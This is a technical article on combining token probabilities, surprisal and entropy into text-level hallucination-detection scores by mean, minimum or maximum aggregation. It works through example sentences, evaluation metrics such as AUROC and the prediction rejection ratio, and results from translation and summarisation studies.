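# Minimum, maximum and mean aggregation of token-level uncertainty in language models

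## Token probabilities, entropy and how a detector is judged

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for each one. Low probabilities are a sign that the text may be wrong, though not a very reliable one. The model tends to put most of its probability on the right continuation when a fact appeared often in the training data; otherwise it tends to spread the probability over many candidates, and the one it writes may well be wrong. Content that is false, or unsupported by the source it should follow, is called hallucination. One family of hallucination detectors uses only the token probabilities and needs little compute.

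A 200-token paragraph has 200 token probabilities, but a reader wants one score for the whole paragraph, or at most one per sentence or claim. Aggregation combines the token-level values into such a score. A detector can average over all the tokens, take the probability of the least likely token, or take the entropy at the step where the probability was most spread out. The choice matters because these scores can rank the same two texts in opposite orders.

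### Surprisal and entropy

At each step the network takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token: greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the network runs again. Each probability pₜ is therefore conditional on all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole output y given a prompt x is a product. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, start their survey of uncertainty scores from this formula:

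P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two prompts to explain why token probabilities and entropy should be related to truth. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi assigns a high probability to "footballer" and a very low one to "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the model has no relevant information, so the distribution is flat and the profession it generates is likely to be made up.

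The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

sₜ = −ln pₜ

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0. The surprisal is 0.69 at probability 0.5, 2.3 at 0.1, and 4.6 at 0.01. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so the surprisals of all the tokens add up to −ln P(y | x). Some papers use base 2 and measure surprisal in bits, which rescales every value but does not change the ranking of texts.

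Token entropy is the surprisal one should expect at a given step, before the decoding rule has picked anything:

Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. It describes the whole distribution at a step, while surprisal measures how unlikely the chosen token was. For example, if one candidate has probability 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is low, at about 0.1 nats. If the model samples the second candidate, that token's surprisal is still 3.9 nats.

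Computing the entropy requires the whole distribution, but people often have only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Manakul and colleagues computed it over five tokens because the GPT-3 interface gave them only the five most probable at each step. According to their appendix, the quantity they implemented is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits, which changes an average but not which step is highest. *The First Token Knows* (2026) takes the top 100 tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one and divides the entropy by its largest possible value, ln 100. Using only the top tokens limits how high the entropy can be. Five rescaled tokens can have an entropy of at most ln 5, about 1.6, whereas a uniform distribution over a thousand tokens has an entropy of 6.9.

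Papers name these measures inconsistently, so it is safer to go by the formula. Since −ln p falls as p rises, the token with the minimum probability is also the token with the maximum surprisal, and papers use both names. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses both within one appendix. Manakul and colleagues write Max(−log p), and *HD-NDEs* (2025) labels the same formula "MaxProb", which sounds like the highest probability. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025), "maximum token probability" does mean the highest probability anywhere in the answer. Vashurin and colleagues use "maximum sequence probability" for one minus the product of all the token probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses "token entropy" for the average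 over the whole output.

### Two example sentences

Two invented sentences about a bridge will serve as a running example, with each word counted as one token.

Sentence A: "The bridge over the river opened to traffic in 1931." The bridge exists, but the model made up the year.

Sentence B, "Townspeople finally got the river crossing they had long wanted," is true. A writer could have phrased it in many other ways, so none of its words was certain in advance.

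| Sentence | Tokens | Probability of each | Surprisal of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | the nine words before the year | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| A | "1931" | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| B | all ten words | 0.60 | 0.511 |

A good detector should rate A as more suspect than B. Ranking them by their least probable token gives that order, but ranking them by average surprisal reverses it. The entropies can't be calculated from the table, because they depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the tokens the model did not write.

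### Access to the probabilities

Manakul and colleagues call a method grey-box if it uses the model's output probabilities, black-box if it has only the text, and white-box if it reads the activations, the numbers inside the network. Black-box methods usually make up for the missing probabilities by sampling. SelfCheckGPT, for example, draws 20 more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree with the first. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe a white-box method in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, that read the activations at each token and estimate the chance that the token belongs to a made-up name, date or citation. In their benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues instead classify any method that needs output probabilities as white-box, including the minimum, maximum and mean scores.

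Grey-box scores need almost no extra computation, since the model has already produced the probabilities, but those probabilities have become harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns the log probability of each output token along with up to five alternatives per position. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model supports the option only with its reasoning effort set to "none" (the default), and the older models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same restriction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they offer no grey-box access, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still return log probabilities at that setting. For Claude, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the log probability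 field as always empty. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines get the full distribution.

### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

To judge a detector, researchers collect outputs, decide which of them are wrong, and check whether the wrong ones got the higher scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from lowering a threshold through the scores and plotting the share of errors above it (the recall) against the share of correct items above it (the false positive rate). The area has a simpler reading, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, use as their definition:

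AUROC = P(a random correct item scores lower than a random incorrect item)

Suppose two false sentences score 3.0 and 1.0, and three true ones score 2.0, 0.8 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a false sentence with a true one, and the false one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many errors. The best probe of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct entities, it caught only 72% of the false ones. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also catch different shares of the errors at the same false-positive rate. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, scored 0.71 on the same data, as did token entropy. When each wrongly flagged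 10% of the correct entities, semantic entropy caught 39% of the false ones and token entropy caught 30%.

AUROC also takes no account of how common errors are, but the area under the precision-recall curve does. Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, and for random scores it equals the share of errors in the data. Annotators marked 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences in the SelfCheckGPT data as at least partly false, so a random detector of false sentences has an area of 72.96 out of 100 on that data. Comparing these areas across datasets can therefore easily mislead. When Vashurin and colleagues scored claims in generated biographies by the joint probability of their tokens, the area was 0.33 for English text from Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Russian text from Vikhr 7B. Yet AUROC was lower for the Russian text, at 0.59 against 0.65. The Russian area was larger because 58.6% of the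 Russian claims lacked support, compared with 20.5% of the English ones.

Both areas need a yes-or-no label, which suits a trivia answer better than a translation. Rejection curves do without one. Throw out the most uncertain outputs first, and plot the average quality of what is left against the share thrown out. Take ten answers, four of them wrong. Discarding four at random leaves an accuracy of 60% on average, a perfect ranking leaves 100%, and a detector that puts three of the wrong answers among its four most suspect leaves five right out of six, or 83%. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) does this comparison over the whole curve:

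PRR = (detector's area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0. *ReDAct* (2026) computes the curve only up to 50% rejection, because rejecting nearly everything can inflate the quality of what remains.

Label errors affect all of these measures. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives that when a share p of the labels flips at random, AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2p. With equal numbers of right and wrong items, flipping one label in ten lowers a true AUROC of 0.90 to 0.82. The factor is the same for every detector, so their ranking should not change. Santilli and colleagues call the AUROC estimate unbiased when label errors are random, although they grant that it can drift toward 0.5.

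Labelling mistakes do more harm when they correlate with the detector's score. Many studies label an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, using a measure such as ROUGE-L, and Santilli and colleagues found that this favours short answers. The product of token probabilities also favours short answers, since every extra token makes it smaller, so the detector looks better than it is. In their experiments, answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score under overlap labels but came last when another language model judged correctness. The minimum token probability could be overrated in the same way, because adding tokens to a text can lower the minimum but never raise it.

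AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, so the scores need not be probabilities, and doubling every surprisal changes neither metric. Calibration is a separate and stricter property: of all the items given a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. There is no reason to expect raw token probabilities to be calibrated for the truth of a sentence, because the model splits probability among different wordings as well as different facts. For example, it gives sentence B as a whole a probability of about 0.006, although B is true. To correct for this afterwards, Vashurin and colleagues fitted a monotonic curve from raw score to average quality on held-out examples. Calibration improved and PRR stayed about the same, as expected when the order does not change. Their other method averages quality within bins of similar scores, which can reorder the items and so change PRR unpredictably.

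### Token, claim, sentence or passage

An annotator who labels sentence A token by token marks only "1931" as false, so there is nothing to aggregate. If the annotator instead labels the whole sentence false, the result depends on how the detector combines the scores of its ten words. Comparisons of minimum, maximum and mean are therefore meaningful only relative to the unit being labelled.

Manakul and colleagues labelled each sentence 0 if accurate, 0.5 if partly wrong and 1 if entirely made up, though they acknowledge that one sentence can mix true and false facts. For whole passages, they averaged the sentence labels. Their mean uncertainty score for a passage averages over all its tokens, but their maximum score takes the most uncertain token in each sentence and averages those values across the sentences. The maximum in their passage results is therefore a mean of sentence maxima, and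 it gives little evidence of how well the single most uncertain token would work as a score for a whole passage, which averages 185 tokens in their data.

Claims are smaller than most sentences. Vashurin and colleagues extract them from the text, map each one back to its tokens and compute the score over those tokens only, so a false date and a correct birthplace in the same sentence get separate scores. Obeso and colleagues object that extraction rewrites the text, which breaks the match between claim and tokens, and that it has to wait for the sentence to end. They instead label entities and give each entity's label to all the tokens in it. But in a false "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong, so they score each entity by its highest-scoring token. They apply the same rule to their baselines, so the figures they report for "perplexity", which normally refers to an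 average, come from the most surprising token in each entity.

Finer labels are also harder to get right. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to do the labelling, and on text with planted errors it found 80.6% of them but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Coarser labels, however, leave out what a user most wants to know. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* that most uncertainty-based detectors work on sentences or paragraphs and cannot show which name or number is false. Some errors don't belong to a single name or number. If a model credits a real engineer with a real bridge that someone else designed, only the relation between the two is wrong, so a label on either name would be somewhat arbitrary.

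## Averaging surprisal over the whole text

Mean surprisal is the total surprisal of a text divided by its number of tokens:

mean surprisal = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n = −(1/n) ln P(y | x)

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long text from scoring as highly uncertain merely because it is long. A hundred tokens at probability 0.95 have a total surprisal of 5.13, about the same as sentence B with its ten tokens at 0.60, but their mean surprisal is 0.05, compared with 0.51 for sentence B.

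*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used mean surprisal with the sign reversed to predict the quality of a translation without a human translation for comparison. Mean surprisal is still a common baseline, for example in *LProp* (2026), which deals with uncertainty in language model agents. Translation papers call the sign-reversed version Seq-Logprob, and *HD-NDEs* labels mean surprisal "AvgProb", although a high AvgProb means that the tokens were improbable.

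Sentence A has a mean surprisal of 0.35 and sentence B has 0.51, so the mean ranks the two in the wrong order.

### Geometric and arithmetic means

Perplexity is the exponential of mean surprisal. A perplexity of 5 means the tokens were as improbable, on average, as if the model had chosen each one from five equally likely candidates. One divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the n-th root of their product. All three numbers rank texts identically by uncertainty, so two of the nine baselines in *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), perplexity and the geometric mean, are equivalent for ranking.

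The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is a different score from the mean surprisal. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses a mean of the probabilities as a baseline, once over the whole response and once over the answer tokens only.

| Text | Mean surprisal | Perplexity | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, 10 tokens | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
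| B, 10 tokens | 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A extended to 40 tokens | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when every token has the same probability, as in B. They differ most in how much one very improbable token changes them. If the probability of "1931" were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the mean surprisal of A would rise to 0.81 and A would rightly look worse than B, but the arithmetic mean would hardly change. Even if that probability were zero, the arithmetic mean would be 0.855, so no year could make A look worse than B by this measure.

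Fomicheva and colleagues point out that the word probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 have the same arithmetic mean as 0.5 and 0.5, though the model may have behaved quite differently in the two cases. The score they define averages logarithms, so it does separate these pairs, with a mean surprisal of 1.20 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Their general point still applies to this score, because 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean surprisal as 0.3 and 0.3. To capture the variation that the average hides, they also compute the standard deviation of the log-probabilities, which is 0.88 for A and zero for B and so puts this pair in the right order. However, any sentence that mixes predictable grammar words with freely chosen content words will also have a large spread, whether or not it is true.

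### Dilution

The last row of the table extends sentence A with 30 more tokens at probability 0.95. The year is as false as before, but the mean surprisal has dropped from 0.35 to 0.12. If one token has surprisal s and all the others have surprisal b, the mean is

b + (s − b) / n

In sentence A, s − b is 2.94, so the false year adds 0.29 to the mean of a 10-token text, 0.07 at 40 tokens and 0.015 at 200. This decrease in one token's effect as the text gets longer is called dilution. For A to score as badly as B, the year would need a probability of just under 0.01 in the 10-token version and about one in a hundred million in the 40-token version.

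Other averages have the same problem. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, trained a classifier to mark hallucinated tokens in translations from Sinhala to English, then scored each sentence by the share of its tokens that were marked, which is an average of zeros and ones. On their validation data, flagging any sentence with at least one marked token gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.96. Flagging only sentences with more than 20% of their tokens marked gave 0.57.

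*IUQ* (2026) reports that scores from token probabilities become less effective as generations get longer, and instead computes them on short answers about each claim. *INSIDE* (2024) argues that averaging cannot capture the uncertainty of a whole sentence because it gives tokens equal weight, though they contribute unequally to the sentence's meaning.

Dividing by n does not remove the effect of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty scores against output length for translation, summarisation and school mathematics problems. The joint probability of the output made longer texts look less certain, but perplexity and mean token entropy (the average of the token entropies) fell as outputs got longer, making them look more certain. Translation quality did not improve to match. On German-to-English text from Llama 3.1 8B,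 two of three automatic quality measures showed no significant change with length and the third got worse. On the mathematics problems, longer solutions were wrong more often, even though perplexity and mean token entropy rated them as more certain.

One possible reason is that the opening of a text is hard to predict, while later tokens can be predicted from more context. If the first token has a surprisal of 2 and each later token has 0.3, the mean is 0.64 for a five-token text and 0.34 for a forty-token text, even if neither contains an error.

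Their correction subtracts from each text's score the value that the fitted line predicts for its length. For tasks where quality itself depends on length, they fit a second line to labelled examples and add that part of the trend back. Averaged over models and translation datasets, with quality measured by COMET (a neural measure of translation quality), this raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy. The gains were 0.09 and 0.08 on the mathematics problems, but only 0.01 for each on summaries. The correction can't help with sentences A and B because both have ten tokens, so it subtracts the same amount from each and leaves their order unchanged.

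### Mean token entropy

Fomicheva and colleagues worried that the probability of the chosen token tends to be overconfident, so they also averaged the entropy of the whole distribution at each step:

mean token entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

Mean token entropy is closely related to mean surprisal, since token entropy is expected surprisal. If the decoder samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, the two means differ only by chance, and the gap tends to shrink as the text gets longer. Greedy decoding always chooses the token with the lowest surprisal. Entropy is a weighted average of the surprisals of all possible tokens, so under greedy decoding mean surprisal cannot exceed mean token entropy.

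Averaging entropies dilutes a single bad step in the same way. Suppose the model spread its probability evenly over twenty possible years at the last word of sentence A, for an entropy of 3.00. Suppose also that at every other step in both sentences, the probability not assigned to the chosen word went to a single alternative. The remaining steps of A then have an entropy of 0.20 each, and those of B have 0.67 each. The means are 0.48 for A and 0.67 for B, so the true sentence again looks worse. Extending A to 40 tokens lowers its mean to 0.27.

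### When the trouble is spread over many tokens

Averaging should work much better when an error raises the surprisal of most of the text. If the surprisal of ordinary tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean of n tokens has a standard deviation of 0.8/√n, which is 0.25 for ten tokens and 0.13 for forty. An error that adds 0.3 to every token raises the mean by 0.3 at either length, which is 1.2 standard deviations at ten tokens and 2.4 at forty. An error that adds 3 to a single token also raises the mean by 1.2 standard deviations at ten tokens, but by only 0.6 at forty. Extra length therefore makes a widespread error easier to detect from the mean and a local one harder. Real surprisals are not independent, so the exact figures are unreliable, but length should still have these opposite effects.

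Machine translation is a natural test because translation models sometimes produce output unrelated to the source sentence. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a small translation model, with about 77 million parameters, on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs. The model then translated the German side of the remaining third, which they had filtered down to about 1.3 million cleaner pairs. Earlier researchers had often provoked hallucinations by corrupting the input or the training data, but these arose naturally. Because they were rare, the team searched for them by taking the 250 worst-scored translations from each of their detectors and another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators judged 2,048 of the resulting 3,415 translations to be correct, 1,073 to contain less severe errors and 294 to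 be hallucinations.

In this study, a hallucination is a translation detached from its source. In 118 cases, the translation was completely detached. For example, a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 were strongly but not fully detached, and 86 were "oscillatory", meaning they wrongly repeated words or phrases.

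Seq-Logprob was the best of the detectors that needed no reference translation, and it did about as well as COMET, which needs one. It beat several scores designed specifically to detect hallucinations, including two based on abnormal attention to the source. The team also tried it as the first stage of a repair system. Of 200 translations that Seq-Logprob flagged, 33% were correct. After the system generated ten alternatives for each and a quality model picked one, 85% were correct.

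The original study reported which translations each detector flagged at a fixed threshold. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports the AUROC of Seq-Logprob on the same data, and the share of translations without hallucinations that the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

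| Hallucinations | AUROC | Wrongly flagged at 90% recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.83 | 59% |
| Fully detached | 0.96 | 5% |
| Strongly detached | 0.80 | 65% |
| Oscillatory | 0.71 | 73% |

These figures fit the argument about averaging fairly well. The score is excellent when the whole output is wrong and mediocre when part of it has some basis in the source. The poor result on oscillatory hallucinations probably has a different cause, since a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model starts repeating it.

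In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) plotted the scores and found that the less severe errors were distributed much like correct translations. Strongly detached hallucinations formed two clusters, one near the full hallucinations and one near the less severe errors. At the threshold that caught 90% of all hallucinations, only 13.9% of the flagged translations were hallucinations, compared with about 9% for random flagging.

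Two features of the design limit what one can conclude about factual errors. First, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins did not count a mistranslated name or date, such as the wrong date in sentence A, as a hallucination, because the output was still an attempt to translate that part of the source. Their best detector for errors in names and dates was a classifier trained to spot replaced tokens. Its sentence score is the share of tokens it marks, which is also an average, so its advantage came from its training rather than from a better way of combining tokens. Second, the data includes only translations that at least one detector had scored badly. It therefore omits any hallucination that all the detectors missed, and many of its correct translations are unusually hard cases, so the AUROC on ordinary translations could be higher or lower.

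### Later translation results

Some later detectors did better than Seq-Logprob on the same German-English data. Dale and colleagues tested ALTI, which estimates how much of each output token comes from the source and averages that over the output. Its AUROC was 0.85 on all hallucinations, against 0.83 for Seq-Logprob, and 0.99 against 0.94 on fully detached ones. They suggest that ALTI does best on full detachment because it, too, averages over every token. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of source and translation, reached 0.92 on all hallucinations. The optimal-transport detector, which measures how far the attention pattern is from those of good translations, reached 0.87.

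Not all of these gains carried over to other languages. For *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues had professional translators annotate output from a 600-million-parameter multilingual model in 18 translation directions. Among the detectors from earlier work, Seq-Logprob was the most stable across directions, while the optimal-transport detector performed close to chance. BLASER 2.0-QE, a model trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning, matched the best methods on well-resourced languages and beat them on low-resource ones. *OTTAWA* (2024), which uses the same data, reports only 145 to 197 examples per language pair, so small differences within one pair mean little.

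When the team scored single words instead of sentences, ALTI did better than log-probability, the reverse of the sentence-level result. Perhaps the surprisal of any one word is a weak clue, and the sentence score works because it combines many of them. A very short text has few words to combine. In one example, the model correctly translated the one-word input "Kemet." as "Kemet.", but the mean surprisal was 2.76, higher than for several real hallucinations.

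Researchers working on translation with large language models have since used other detectors. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used BLASER 2.0-QE to collect hallucinated translations for training. In the Sinhala study, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.88 on sentences with planted errors, against 0.97 for the trained classifier. When Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tuned a weighted combination of detectors, log-probability got a weight of zero. Their log-probability score is a sum over tokens, so unlike the mean, it penalises length.

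They also ran eight translation systems on ordinary sentences and checked whether translations with lower log-probability had a higher share of marked tokens. The rank correlation was −0.44 for one of the weakest systems and only −0.10 for one of the strongest. Nobody checked these translations by hand, so some of the marks are surely false alarms. But if most of them are right, a good system's remaining errors are largely ones it makes with confidence, and they can't be detected by averaging its token probabilities.

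## Scoring a text by its least probable token

The minimum token probability of a text is the lowest probability among the tokens the model wrote:

minimum token probability = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Sentence A scores 0.05, because of "1931", and sentence B scores 0.60. A low score marks a text as suspect, so the minimum ranks A, the false sentence, as worse than B, while the mean ranks B as worse. Adding 30 tokens at probability 0.95 to A leaves its minimum at 0.05, so the extra tokens do not dilute the score.

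CVS Health's *Minimum Token Probability* documentation describes the score as finding a response's "weakest link" and uses it directly as a confidence between 0 and 1, although raw token probabilities are not calibrated to the likelihood that a response is true. *Information Value* (2023), which measures how predictable utterances are, includes the same quantity under the name maximum surprisal, on the idea that one very surprising element can drive the surprisal of the whole utterance. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024) uses the minimum token probability as one of four features in a trained detector.

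### One false detail makes a sentence false

A sentence with nine correct details and a wrong year is still false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise count a generated text as an error if it contains one or more plausible falsehoods. Suppose a text makes k claims and claim i is true with probability qᵢ. However the claims depend on one another,

P(all claims are true) ≤ min(q₁, q₂, …, qₖ)

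because the whole text cannot be more likely to be true than its least likely claim. An average has no such property. Nine claims at 0.99 and one at 0.05 average 0.90, yet the chance that all ten are true is at most 0.05.

The minimum gives only an upper limit on the probability that every claim in a text is true. If ten independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the minimum is 90%, but the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. A detector that uses only the minimum therefore misses small uncertainties that add up.

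A bigger problem with moving from claims to tokens is that the qᵢ are probabilities of truth, whereas a token's probability also depends on the choice of wording. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lowest Span Confidence* that a single improbable token, such as a rare but correct name, need not indicate a hallucination. The minimum can work only to the extent that false details are less probable than the least probable tokens in true text.

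### Why invented names and numbers tend to be improbable

Grammar and general knowledge narrow the last word of sentence A to a year, probably one in which people were building bridges of that kind. A model that has learned nothing about this particular bridge has no information to distinguish between those years. If 20 years are equally plausible, each gets a probability of 0.05, so whichever one the decoder selects will be an improbable token in an otherwise fluent sentence.

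Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates would give each one, including the correct one, a probability of about 0.0027.

If a model guesses evenly among the dates of the year and writes the day as one token and the month as another, a typical day gets a probability of about 0.033 and the month then gets about 0.083. The minimum is 0.033, twelve times the probability of the whole date. Two equally uncertain models can therefore get different minima because their vocabularies split text differently.

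The meaning of a low token probability also depends on the decoding rule. If greedy decoding chose a token with a probability of 0.05, no other token was more probable, so the probability was spread over at least 20 candidates. If the token was sampled, another token may have been much more probable. The sampled token is then also suspect, but because it was an unlikely draw, and a second sample would probably give the more probable token.

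*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) looked for the drop in probability in summaries where human annotators had marked the spans that the source document did not support. The summaries came from several older systems, and the probabilities came from a different model, Flan-T5 XL. The first token of an unsupported span had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for supported tokens. Probabilities varied widely around these averages, so any threshold must misclassify many tokens.

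They then used the drop to change what a model writes. In one example, the source document is about living with a dog and mentions no place. If the summary starts "I live in", it has to continue with a place, but no city gets much probability. Their method rejects any token below a threshold, 0.2 for Flan-T5 XL, and backs up until it finds another way to continue, such as "I live with my dog." With greedy decoding on the Newsroom dataset of news articles, this raised AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the source, from 0.765 to 0.821. On two other news datasets the gain was about 0.03. The method could reject many harmless tokens and still produce an average gain of this size, since rejecting a token usually leads only to a rewording.

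### Doubt gathers at the start of a name

Suppose a model is uncertain who designed a bridge and writes "Isambard". It then assigns high probability to "Kingdom" and "Brunel", whether or not Brunel designed the bridge. Only the first token's probability reflects uncertainty about the designer, while the others mostly reflect how predictable the rest of the name is.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) builds this into a lemma. If a name has T tokens and every token after the first has a probability near 1, the geometric mean over the name is approximately

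p₁^(1/T)

With p₁ = 0.05 and four tokens, that comes to 0.47. Averaging can therefore hide uncertainty about a name even when only the name's own tokens are averaged, whereas the minimum stays at 0.05. The lemma assumes that the later tokens are nearly certain, which needs to be tested empirically.

Early evidence came from summaries of BBC articles, 500 of which had human labels. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that the BART summarization model's entropy averaged 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported span and 2.39 at supported tokens. For a transformer trained only on those articles, the figures were 4.20 and 3.69.

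Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, compared token positions within hallucinated spans. They used RAGTruth, a corpus of answers, summaries and descriptions in which annotators marked the passages that the supplied documents did not support. For text from three Llama-2 models and Mistral 7B, they recomputed the next-token distribution at every step and measured how well each uncertainty signal separated hallucinated tokens from all the others. Both entropy and the token's improbability reached an AUROC close to 0.8 at the first token of a span, but every signal was only slightly better than chance at later tokens. The median span had six to eight tokens, so these signals could barely distinguish most of the tokens in a typical hallucination from other text.

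This result favours the minimum, which can detect an error from a single improbable token. But the AUROC of 0.8 may partly reflect the position of these tokens at the start of phrases. Snel and Oh compared first hallucinated tokens with all correct tokens, including grammar words and the easily predicted endings of true names. The first token of a true name is also harder to predict than those, so the AUROC may well be lower when the comparison is limited to first tokens of true names. The detectability of the first hallucinated token also varied a lot within individual responses.

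Short answers allow a cleaner comparison because right and wrong answers start at the same point. *The First Token Knows* tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions, scoring each answer only by the entropy at its first meaningful token. This gave a mean AUROC of 0.820. Sampling ten more answers and checking how many agreed in meaning with the original gave 0.793, although the difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Adding the agreement score to the first-token score raised AUROC by an average of 0.021. For short answers like these, the first token therefore already captures most of the uncertainty that sampling can detect.

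The least probable token in a name is sometimes not the first. In the data of *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), 29 of the 69 universities have names that start with "University". A model that has no information about where someone studied can still give that token a high probability, and the uncertainty then appears later, at the name of the city or state. The same happens with years if the tokenizer splits them. The "19" of "1931" is nearly certain for a twentieth-century bridge, so the uncertainty falls on "31". Taking the minimum over the whole name or year would catch both cases, which a detector that reads only first tokens would miss.

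Uncertainty can also be spread across tokens. If a model chooses among 20 equally likely names, with four possible first tokens and five possible second tokens after each, the first token has a probability of 0.25 and the second 0.20. The whole name has a probability of 0.05, but its minimum token probability is 0.20. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) compares the entropy of a word's first token with an estimate of the whole word's entropy, made by sampling complete words. The whole-word estimate was consistently higher, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions. Some of the uncertainty about content words therefore comes after the first token.

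Results are weaker for entities in longer text. Yeh and colleagues labelled 18,785 entities (in their usage, any short meaningful unit) in ChatGPT biographies. Errors affected 36% of the numbers and 31% of the proper nouns, but only 12% of the prepositions. Yet surprisal under Llama3-8B separated false entities from true ones with an AUROC of just 0.57. At the threshold with the best F1 score, it caught 74% of the false entities, but only 18% of the entities it flagged were false, compared with 15% of all entities.

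Their setup probably understates how useful the minimum can be. Llama3-8B scored text written by ChatGPT, so its surprisal reflected gaps in its own knowledge, which may differ from ChatGPT's. They also averaged surprisal over each entity's tokens, which hides an improbable first token. This probably matters less, because entities averaged only 1.63 words.

### False alarms grow with length

Every additional token gives a true text another chance to contain something improbable. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in correct text have a probability below 0.05, independently of one another, and that a detector raises an alarm whenever the minimum falls below 0.05. On a correct text of n tokens it raises a false alarm with probability

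1 − 0.99ⁿ

The second column of the table gives this probability. The third gives the AUROC for distinguishing a correct text from one of equal length that contains a single false token whose probability is 0.05.

| Tokens | False alarms on correct text | AUROC for one false token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.57 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.51 |

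The AUROC falls because the minimum increasingly comes from a token unrelated to the error. When the correct text has no token below 0.05, the false text gets the worse score. When both texts contain correct tokens below 0.05, either is about equally likely to have the lower minimum. This is the usual case at 200 tokens, so the detector is hardly better than guessing.

How well the minimum works depends on how improbable the false token is. If only 0.1% of correct tokens were as improbable as the invented year, the AUROC at 200 tokens would still be above 0.8. Long false texts also tend to contain more than one falsehood, so at least one false token is more likely to be very improbable.

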